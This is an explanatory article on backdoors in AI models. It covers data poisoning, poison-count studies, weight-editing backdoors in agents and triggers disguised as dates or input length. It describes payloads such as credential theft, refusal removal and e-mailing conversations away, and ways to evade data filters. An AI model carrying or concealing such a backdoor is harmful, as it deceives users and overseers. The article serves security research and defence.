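# Backdoors from poisoned training data, and why subtle changes by insiders are hard to detect

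## What a backdoor in an AI model is

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behavior, chosen by an attacker, that occurs when a particular feature appears in the input. The rest of the time, the model behaves as its users expect. An attacker can install a backdoor by slipping altered examples into the model's training data or by changing the finished model. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in 2017, in image classifiers, and have since produced them in language models and in AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and use passwords on a person's behalf.

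### How training and testing leave room for a hidden rule

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units (neurons) whose output depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Programmers write the instructions that conventional software follows, but a training algorithm sets a model's weights. The algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error (how far the output is from the desired output), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The weights can end up encoding any pattern in the data that helps reduce the error, even one the developer doesn't know about.

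Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, using smaller sets of example conversations, ratings of its answers and practice tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also train the model further on a small dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. Someone could tamper with the data used at any of these stages. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank poisoning pretraining data and poisoning post-training data as an attacker's main routes.

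Developers cannot read a model's behaviour directly from its weights, so they evaluate it by running it on a sample of test inputs and scoring the outputs. A model that answers 99% of ten thousand test questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but the score provides very little evidence about how it will answer a question with a feature that none of the test questions had.

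### The altered road signs

Training a large network in 2017 could take weeks on many processors, so users often sent the work to a cloud provider or downloaded a network someone else had trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked what kind of network a dishonest provider could return. In their scenario, the customer specifies the network's structure herself and rejects any network that falls below a target accuracy on test images the provider has never seen.

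Their main example was a network that recognises American road signs in photographs taken from a car. The researchers added copies of the training photographs in which each stop sign carried a small sticker, labelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the mixture. This is an example of *data poisoning*, which means deliberately changing or adding training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The sticker is the *trigger*, the feature of the input that activates the backdoor. The *payload* is the behaviour that the trigger activates, in this case reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The *attack success rate* is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The network's *clean behaviour* is how it handles signs without a sticker.

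Gu and colleagues trained three poisoned networks, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as their respective stickers. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. They classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. A poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

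Stickers also confused the honest network, but much less. In a companion test where the attack aimed for any wrong label, they lowered the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the poisoned network's to 1.3%. The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the honest one, so a customer who checked each type of sign separately would have had reason to be suspicious. There was almost nothing to notice in a simpler test on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, where the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

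### Three conditions, and the attacks that resemble a backdoor

The road sign example has the three defining features of a backdoor: an attacker chose the behaviour, a condition in the input (the trigger) activates it, and the model otherwise behaves normally. Gu and colleagues formalised the last two. Let P(x) equal 1 if the input x carries the trigger, and 0 otherwise. The tampered network must reach the customer's target accuracy on her own test data, and for every x with P(x) = 1 it must give an output that the attacker picked and that an honestly trained network would not give. These requirements hardly conflict, because the customer's test data contain no input with P(x) = 1.

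Several other attacks on AI systems share part of this description, and news reports often run them together.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Attacker chooses the behaviour | A condition activates it | Normal otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Training data or weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning that lowers quality | Training data or weights | Only that it gets worse | No | No |
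| Uniform political bias | Training data | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial example | One input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak | The user's prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious code in a model file | Software packed with the weights | Yes | Usually the loading of the file | Yes |

The standard categories come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker controls and what the attacker wants. An attack on *availability* keeps people from getting reliable service from the system, an attack on *integrity* makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and an attack on *privacy* extracts information that should have stayed inside. Backdoors are primarily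 attacks on integrity. The taxonomy also separates data poisoning, where the attacker controls some of the training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses "model poisoning" differently, for any backdoor that training puts into the weights.

Backdoors differ most plainly from poisoning that lowers a model's quality. An attacker who swaps labels at random gets a worse model, and ordinary testing reveals the damage. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates backdoors from this kind of poisoning because a backdoor preserves accuracy on clean inputs. Testing can reveal more targeted damage just as easily. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model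 misread one whole class of inputs 99% of the time. A test set would have exposed the attack because the misreading needed no trigger.

Uniform political bias is not a backdoor either, because it does not depend on a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model that slants all its political answers the least worrying kind of subversion, because standard evaluations can find the slant fairly easily. They rank it below basic backdoors and well below secret loyalties, their term for a hidden disposition to serve one actor without any fixed trigger. The border between bias and backdoor is not sharp, though. If a model slants its answers only when the question concerns one company, its bias is already conditional, and an evaluation without questions about that company would miss it.

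Adversarial examples, prompt injection and jailbreaks have the same three answers in the table as a backdoor. They can also look the same from outside, because an unusual input produces the behaviour an attacker wanted. The difference is whether the attacker changed the model or only the input. An adversarial example is an input with small, calculated changes that lead an unaltered model to a wrong answer. NIST calls this attack *evasion*. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with. They also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were cured, reasonably arguing that neural networks are meant to recognise some property of an input and treat inputs with that property differently.

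Prompt injection plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, so that the model follows them instead of its user's wishes. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft paper on backdoors in agents, that a defender who controls what the model reads can look for the injected instructions and filter them out. But a backdoor's instruction is in the model's weights, and the text that triggers it may be harmless.

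A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safety training, and it too leaves the weights unchanged. But someone can prepare a jailbreak in advance by planting text in the data a model will be trained on. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later went into the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and that users could then get around its safeguards. If that account is right, the case counts as a backdoor, even though users exploited it to jailbreak the model.

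Malicious code in a model file is a more familiar problem than a backdoor. Weights are distributed in files, and some file formats can also carry programs. Synacktiv's *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, a post by a security firm, mentions models on Hugging Face, a public hub where many people download models, that could give an outsider access to a user's computer as soon as the user loaded them. Microsoft names conventional malware scanning as the first line of defence against such code. Malware scanning won't detect a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights with unusual values.

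Vassilev and colleagues write that, among the attacks on predictive systems in the literature, only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the test data, since someone has to put the sticker on the sign. An attacker targeting an agent often does not need to control the test data, because the trigger can be a date or a machine name that the attacker expects to turn up in the agent's ordinary work.

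### A shortcut that nobody planted

Suppose that in a collection of photographs, nearly every speed-limit sign happens to stand beside the same type of lamp post. A network trained on these photographs might learn to answer "speed limit" whenever that lamp post is in view, even if the sign is a stop sign. It would still be highly accurate on test photographs from the same collection. Although no attacker planted it, this rule has the form of a backdoor, because a condition activates an unwanted behaviour and everything else looks normal.

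NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Li and colleagues likewise treat false statements that a model makes up by itself as mainly a reliability problem. Microsoft, however, warns that "benign failures" in building a model, as well as malice, can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

It seems best to keep the attacker in the definition, even though whether a rule is a backdoor then depends partly on how it came about, which the model's weights and behaviour may not show. An investigator who finds that a model misbehaves when some odd feature is present has found a fault, but needs other evidence, such as records of who changed the data and when, before calling it sabotage. The trigger's rarity may be a hint, since an attacker can pick a trigger that never appears in ordinary use, while an accidental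 shortcut comes from something common enough in the training data for the model to learn. But an attacker may prefer a common trigger because the result would pass for an accident.

### A backdoor without poisoned data

The other hard case involves an attacker but no poisoned data. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues described a technique they call Lazarus, which installs a backdoor by directly changing a handful of neurons in a finished model, without retraining the model as a whole.

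Their main result concerns Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that operates a computer through typed commands. After they changed seven neurons, it issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the test sessions without it. They call two larger models equally vulnerable, but their figures for one of these, Qwen3.6-27B, are lower, at 51.0% when they fitted the change to 23 sample sessions and 83.7% when they used 2,393. The altered Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics test and a test of computer tasks.

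TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration of an AI agent with ten altered neurons. The agent was assigned to repair a web server and worked normally for three turns. A routine error message then triggered the backdoor, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside program. This short payload was enough because the downloaded program can do whatever the agent has permission to do.

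All three conditions hold, so Lazarus is a backdoor, and the common description of a backdoor as something a model has *learned* is a little too narrow. The term should cover any such rule in the weights, however it got there. Gu and colleagues had already allowed in 2017 for an attacker who sets a network's weights by hand, and NIST's category of model poisoning can also cover this. Data poisoning is one way to install a backdoor, probably the one available to the most people. A developer who inspected every training example and found them all clean would therefore still not have ruled out a backdoor.

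It is less clear how worried to be about Lazarus itself. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, and according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack. In Zeng and colleagues' test, a detector that an AI agent built flagged 91.4% of the altered models without a copy of the original model, but it also wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the firm Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He complained that Microsoft's announcement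 gave no detection rates, though the paper does. He also made an objection that is harder to answer, which is that catching alterations made for an experiment does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

Few people can change a model's stored weights before its release, but far more can publish text that a training run may later collect. The first question is therefore how a small number of poisoned examples among millions of honest ones can install a rule in the model. The second is how to detect a deliberate change in a model that its developer continually retrains and updates. Papailiopoulos's remedy, comparing the model with the original, works only if there is an original that it should match, and a deliberate change may arrive along with many innocent ones. Zeng and colleagues identify the remaining concern, an employee with write access to the weights.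 Such a person needs no poisoned web page, and may also know which checks the developer will run and who keeps the copy for comparison.

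## How poisoned examples install a hidden rule, and how many it takes

An attacker doesn't need special access to the training algorithm to poison a model. Ordinary training teaches a network the attacker's rule in the same way it teaches it to recognise stop signs, because learning either one reduces the error on the training examples. A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough, even among millions of clean ones, mainly because clean examples rarely contain the trigger and so do little to correct what the model learns about it.

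### Why clean examples offer little resistance

Gu and colleagues poisoned a road-sign network's training data with photographs of stop signs that had a sticker and the label "speed limit". When training first reaches one of these photographs, the network outputs "stop", because the sign looks like every other stop sign. The error is large, so the algorithm changes all the weights that contributed to the output. Some of those weights respond to the red octagon, and the next few correctly labeled stop signs move them back to where they were. Others respond to the sticker. Photographs without the sticker leave these weights mostly unchanged, and the next poisoned photograph moves them further in the same direction. Eventually the sticker affects the output more than the octagon does, and the network gives the attacker's label on poisoned photographs. The error on them is then small, so they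 change the weights much less.

The *poison count* is the number of poisoned examples, and the *poison share* is the fraction of the training data they make up. If clean examples had no effect on the weights that respond to the trigger, only the count would matter.

### Forty updates in a toy classifier

A simple logistic classifier makes this precise. Suppose it adds up the evidence that a sign is a stop sign into a score s, then converts s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An ordinary stop sign scores +3, which gives a probability of 95%. A sticker adds w, the trigger weight, to the score, so a stop sign with a sticker scores 3 + w. The trigger weight starts at 0 and is the only number that can change.

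After each example, the usual training rule changes w by

Δw = −0.1 × (p − y) × t

Here 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The label y is 1 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit", and t is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 if it doesn't. A poisoned example has y = 0 and t = 1, so it lowers w by 0.1 × p. The first one lowers it by 0.095, and the steps shrink as p, the classifier's probability for "stop", falls.

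| Poisoned updates | Trigger weight w | Score with sticker | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 95% |
| 10 | −0.93 | 2.07 | 89% |
| 20 | −1.77 | 1.23 | 77% |
| 30 | −2.48 | 0.52 | 63% |
| 40 | −3.04 | −0.04 | 49% |

The fortieth update takes the score just past zero, where the two answers are equally likely. Treating the updates as a continuous process gives nearly the same number, the integral of (1 + e^(−s))/0.1 from s = 0 to s = 3, which is 10 × (3 + 1 − e^(−3)), or about 39.5.

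A clean example has t = 0, so its Δw is exactly zero. The sticker therefore reaches even odds after forty poisoned examples, whether those forty make up 0.4% of the data, as they do with ten thousand clean examples, or 0.0004%, as they do with ten million.

Even here, the figure of 40 updates depends on the learning rate and on how reliably the attacker wants to trigger the wrong answer. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of updates needed. An attacker who wants the wrong answer with 90% probability, rather than 50%, needs about 140 updates.

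Real networks differ from the toy model in ways that mostly help the defender. They have no weight reserved for the trigger, so they must learn to detect the sticker using weights that also serve other purposes. Clean examples keep adjusting those weights, so clean training can weaken a backdoor even if no clean example contains the trigger. Each poisoned stop sign also makes a real network slightly less confident about clean ones, a drawback for the attacker that the toy model misses because it holds the other weights fixed. Finally, real training usually averages the corrections from a batch of examples before changing any weight, so fifty poisoned examples in one batch produce one larger update, which may teach the model less than fifty separate updates.

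The toy model's most important assumption is that no honest sign has a sticker. Suppose instead that one honest photograph in ten thousand shows a correctly labelled stop sign with a sticker. A dataset of ten million then contains a thousand of them, and each pushes w back up whenever it falls. Forty poisoned examples would fail against a thousand honest ones. Success now depends on the share of poisoned examples among those that contain the trigger, so the number the attacker needs grows with the dataset. The argument for a constant number therefore holds only if the trigger is rare in clean data.

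Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove a more general version of this for linear classifiers. They let clean examples vary somewhat in the direction of the trigger, and find that an attack works best in the direction where clean data vary least, because the clean data there do little to counteract the trigger. They also find that too strong a trigger in the training data weakens the attack. A sticker on a real sign can only be so large, but the attacker can use a sticker of any size in the training data. Beyond a certain strength, the poisoned training examples become so easy to classify that they produce hardly any error and stop changing the weights, and the attack then works less well with the modest sticker on the real sign. In an image network trained on two classes of small photographs, with 5% poisoned data, the attack likewise became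 more effective and then less effective as the training trigger grew stronger.

### How strong the trigger has to be

In the toy, the sticker is either there or not. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, let the attacker choose the trigger's strength and ask how much stronger it must become as the poison share falls. Their data are two overlapping clouds of points, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts each by a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger), and gives them the other class's label. The model is a single artificial neuron whose output combines a linear part with one squared term, which is simple enough that they can calculate its clean accuracy and attack success rate exactly.

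When the amount of poison, π, is small, any loss of accuracy on clean data is proportional to π², so a tenth of the poison causes a hundredth of the loss. The poison moves the boundary between the classes slightly towards one of them, and the accuracy that class loses is nearly offset by what the other gains. A customer who tests the model on clean data will therefore see almost no drop in accuracy.

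Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also derive that the loss of clean performance grows with the square of the poison share for a broad class of smooth models. In their own language models, however, the loss grew as a non-integer power of the share, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They used larger shares than backdoor attackers do and did not measure whether any attack worked, so their result bears on how visible the poison is rather than how much an attacker needs, but it is still a reason not to rely on the exact square.

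The required trigger strength depends on whether the network learns *features*, meaning whether training reshapes its internal detectors or only changes how the output combines them. In the model without feature learning, training puts weight on the trigger in proportion to πα, where π is the poisoned fraction of the data and α is the trigger strength. The trigger's effect on a test input is this weight multiplied by α again, so the overall effect is proportional to πα². To keep that constant as π shrinks, α has to grow as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundred times less poison needs a trigger ten times stronger.

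With feature learning, the poison switches on the squared term, which becomes a detector for the trigger. The detector's size is proportional to πα², and its response to a triggered input contributes another factor of α². The effect is therefore proportional to πα⁴, so α only has to grow as π^(−1/4) to keep the effect the same. With a hundred times less poison, the trigger has to be about 3.2 times stronger. Neural networks are easier to attack because they can form new detectors, which is also what makes them useful.

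Seddik and Seddik checked the two exponents on synthetic data and on three standard image collections, and the fitted slopes were close to −1/2 and −1/4. On handwritten digits with 1% poison and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. But these tests used artificial points with the averages and spread of each image collection, not actual images. A separate experiment with a trained network did show that feature learning lowers the trigger strength needed. They also seem to make a mistake when they write that a trigger works more easily in a direction where the data vary a lot. Their formula implies the reverse, in agreement with Flynn and colleagues.

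Seddik and Seddik present their theory as helping to explain a constant poison count, but the theory is only consistent with one and doesn't prove it. Taken literally, the formula requires a fixed share of poison for a trigger of fixed strength, so the count would have to grow in proportion to the clean data. This differs from the toy example because every clean point in Seddik and Seddik's data varies a little in the trigger's direction. Each point therefore slightly counteracts the poison, and these effects add up. Feature learning makes the required trigger strength rise more slowly. If the clean data grow twentyfold and the count stays the same, the trigger has to be about 2.1 times stronger, compared with 4.5 times without feature learning. A strange string of characters in a prompt may already be several times stronger than it needs to be, in which case the dilution would have no visible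 effect. That is a plausible explanation for language models, but the theory's tests went no lower than poison shares of 1%, and the experiments that need explaining used shares thousands of times smaller.

### 72 models and 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran those experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share soon becomes an unrealistic amount to poison. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% of the data would have been 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length the researchers used.

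They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

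The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens picked at random. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model useless on certain documents, but the researchers chose it mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

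They measured success by *perplexity*, which is low for predictable text and high for text that looks random. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a perplexity increase of more than 200, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text and still learned the backdoor. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in every run, after the model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. This pattern was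 clearest in the runs with 500.

It is easy to read too much into the widely cited figure of 250. Souly and colleagues did not test any count between 100 and 250, so the true threshold for this payload could be anywhere in that range. Model size and the amount of clean data also rise together in the main comparison, which makes their effects hard to separate. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and that might roughly offset the dilution by clean text. The runs on half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range of data and only for the two smaller model sizes.

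### Switching languages and dropping refusals

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with other payloads and other kinds of training, which strengthens the case that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In one set of experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. This is harder than producing gibberish because the output has to remain coherent. They took a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the weights) from halfway through the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed pretraining with poisoned examples mixed in. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5% by changing how often a batch contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned.

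For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate was about the same regardless of their share of the training data, except that the attack needed more examples in total when poisoned batches contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which fits the point about batches in the toy example. They expect this exception to matter little in practice, because a real attacker's documents would rarely land in the same batch.

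With the learning rate held equal, Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from near the end all reached a high attack success rate after four fully poisoned batches. The last checkpoint had seen about four times as much clean text as the first but was no harder to poison.

For fine-tuning, the researchers used a more dangerous payload. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They varied the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and across that range the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a similar-looking phrase in its place.

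Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same pattern. With the language-switching payload, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. With the refusal payload, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI has not published the details of how its service trains models.

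"Near-constant" in the title is fair, because the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning rose slightly with the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas in which this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. On their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples for an 80% success rate. They warn that many other formulas would fit equally well over the range they tested, so it would be unwise to extrapolate this one to a trillion examples.

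The learning rate mattered far more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 in the language-switching experiment raised the number of examples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. The toy classifier correctly predicts an increase, but a sixteenfold one. The order of the data mattered too. Poison worked best when it was spread throughout fine-tuning. When it all came at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly undid its effect.

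### An agent that needed about a thousand examples

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried a payload closer to what a real attacker might want. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned agent for others to download. The agent carries out computer tasks correctly until the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year. From then on, it still does the tasks but also sends the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in its replies.

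To find out how many poisoned examples this takes, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, 161 times. Each run used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the payload appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the hidden rule, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 examples and above. The researchers found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the poisoned share of the data instead of the count. These results support Souly and colleagues, but the test was narrower because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning experiments.

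Near the threshold, the result depended on the random seed. In one case, four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training error, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The number of poisoned examples is therefore better thought of as setting the probability of a backdoor. An attacker who controls the training can test the result and try again, but someone who plants documents on the web for a company to collect gets only one try per model.

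In SilentCall, the share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed confined to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent learned the payload but often produced it without the trigger too. Only 7 of the 27 backdoors installed this way kept the payload to at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. The clean examples teach the agent to behave normally when the trigger is absent. With too few of them, the payload appears on ordinary requests, which can expose the backdoor. An attacker who poisons web text for pretraining will never come close to outnumbering the clean data, but one who assembles a small fine-tuning dataset could.

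### What is constant and what is not

In each of these settings, the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the dataset did. Adding clean data is therefore a weak defence. Doubling a dataset with clean examples halves the poisoned share, but on this evidence does little to stop the poison from working.

The number itself is not constant from one setting to the next.

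| Experiment | Model and stage | What counted as success | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B, pretraining | Gibberish after the trigger | 250 worked, 100 failed |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | German on over 80% of triggered inputs | 50 to 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | Theft of credentials on at least 90% of triggered requests | None below 750, common from about 1,000 |

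These figures differ by more than a factor of ten, and it's hard to know why, because the experiments differ in nearly everything. The credential payload is more intricate than a switch to German, but SilentCall's trigger is also harder to learn. Every training example in SilentCall contains a date, and the agent has to tell one year from the others, so the clean examples weaken the poison's effect more than they would if the trigger were a string that never appeared in them. The two groups also used different learning rates and definitions of success. No experiment has yet varied only the payload's complexity and measured how much more poison a more complex payload needs.

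*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies small add-on sets of weights that people share to customise a model. An attack became reliable at 23 poisoned examples on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while 15 or fewer were enough on a related model with 7 billion. So very few poisoned examples can be enough when the fine-tuning dataset is small, and in this case the larger model needed fewer.

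### Simple payloads, modest models and filtered data

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) correctly objects that Souly and colleagues' 250 documents taught models only to produce gibberish, which does not show that 250 could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues themselves left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and SilentCall suggests that it may. The closest test in pretraining is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in which agents ran an attacker's command reliably only with the largest model and 0.1% poison. That is about 100 million tokens in their dataset, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. Their agents also went through later clean training that the gibberish models did not, so the extra poison may have been needed for the backdoor to survive that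 training as well as to teach the harder behaviour.

But a simple payload can sometimes produce a complicated effect. The web-server agent with ten altered neurons had to issue only one short download command. How hard a payload is to learn depends on the complexity of the model's own output, which an attacker can keep simple.

The largest model also had only 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, and developers often train models on much more text per parameter than Souly and colleagues did. None of the 2026 experiments repeats the fixed-count pretraining test above 13 billion parameters. The SilentCall and add-on weights experiments involved fine-tuning models of at most 8 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion.

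*ToxScreen* (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and its results don't fit any simple rule about size. A payload that made models misclassify their inputs worked almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and well on the one with 70 billion. It worked only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, even though that model was the easiest to backdoor with a payload that switched off refusals. A payload that slanted the sentiment of answers installed at four sizes but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion parameters. These experiments compare whether backdoors installed, not how many examples each one took, so they don't contradict the finding that the number of examples needed stays constant across model sizes. They show that an attack that works on one model can fail on another of similar size.

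My best guess is that size does not protect frontier models, since in each of the controlled comparisons the larger model was as easy to poison as the smaller one, or easier. But I can't estimate from this how many poisoned examples it would take to backdoor a frontier model, and 250 should not be quoted as that number.

An attacker still has to get the poison into the training data. Souly and colleagues put their documents there directly. To argue that an outsider could do it, they cite earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who estimated that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would be far more than 250 documents. None of these experiments tested how much of the poison would survive the filters that developers use to remove junk and duplicates.

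The constant count refers to documents that reach the model, and the attacker may have to publish many more. If a filter removes 99 of every 100 poisoned pages, the attacker must publish 25,000 to get 250 through. That number still does not grow with the amount of honest text, so better filtering protects a developer more than adding data does. Pages that trail off into random characters are among the easiest poison to filter out, but an attacker who expects a filter will write poison that reads like ordinary text.

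## Triggers and poisoned data that look ordinary

An attacker who expects checks has to hide both the trigger and the poisoned examples. The trigger should look ordinary to anyone monitoring the deployed model's inputs, and the examples should look ordinary to anyone inspecting the data before training. Hiding one doesn't hide the other. SilentCall's trigger was only a date, but its poisoned examples showed an agent sending its user's credentials elsewhere, and anyone who read one would have known something was wrong.

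### Triggers, from strange strings to the length of the input

The simplest trigger for a language model is a string of characters that almost never occurs in clean text. Training on clean data does little to counteract such a trigger, but it is also the easiest kind to find. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a known poisoned dataset whose trigger was an invented word. The first compared how often each word occurred with its frequency in a reference dataset, and it caught every poisoned example without flagging any clean ones. The second, a language model that looked for suspicious themes, also caught every poisoned example but flagged 6% of the clean ones. Another drawback of a strange string is that someone has to get it into the model's input.

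Attackers have since disguised triggers in many ways. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) lists invisible characters, a distinctive writing style, an unusual sentence structure and natural-sounding phrases. Ordinary words also work as triggers. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which the trigger was the name of a well-known AI company, and poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of negative answers from 0% to 40%. In another attack, a model wrote malicious code when its prompt gave a particular year. The trigger can also be a topic or, for an agent, an ordinary file path.

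With triggers like these, the attacker can rely on honest users to set off the backdoor. But clean training data will often contain the trigger too, which tends to weaken the backdoor, and a tester may set it off by accident. If the trigger is a future date, testers won't set off the backdoor before then unless they change the date themselves.

Wen and colleagues used the length of the input as the trigger, rather than any particular words. Most language models process all the tokens of an input in parallel, so their designers add information about each token's position. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input. A model can also infer the input's length from this information and learn a rule based on that length.

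The researchers fine-tuned four open models of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters to sort news articles by topic. The poisoned examples were articles of the chosen length, labeled with the attacker's topic. They tried three length rules: at least a certain length, within a band of lengths, and exactly one length. The attack success rate was above 96% for every model and rule, and accuracy on other articles hardly changed. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, the exact-length rule lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 91.0%.

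With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average. A clean model also gave the attacker's topic for 25% of the articles, because some of them were about that topic. The backdoor's own effect is therefore smaller than the 91.4% success rate, though still large.

Clean data are bound to include some inputs of the trigger length. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such articles with correct labels, the exact-length rule's success rate fell to 78.1%, but the minimum-length rule still worked 94.9% of the time. The model also learned the length threshold imprecisely. In a version where the payload was to reveal the developer's confidential instructions, the model revealed them on 15% of inputs four tokens too short, and on 100% only when inputs were three tokens past the threshold.

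A user can set off this backdoor just by continuing the conversation, because the trigger is the conversation's length. In one test, the payload was a command to e-mail the conversation to an outside address. The model issued the command with the right contents in 1 of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 24 of 32 conversations longer than 700. Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the harm depends on whether the surrounding software runs such a command without human approval.

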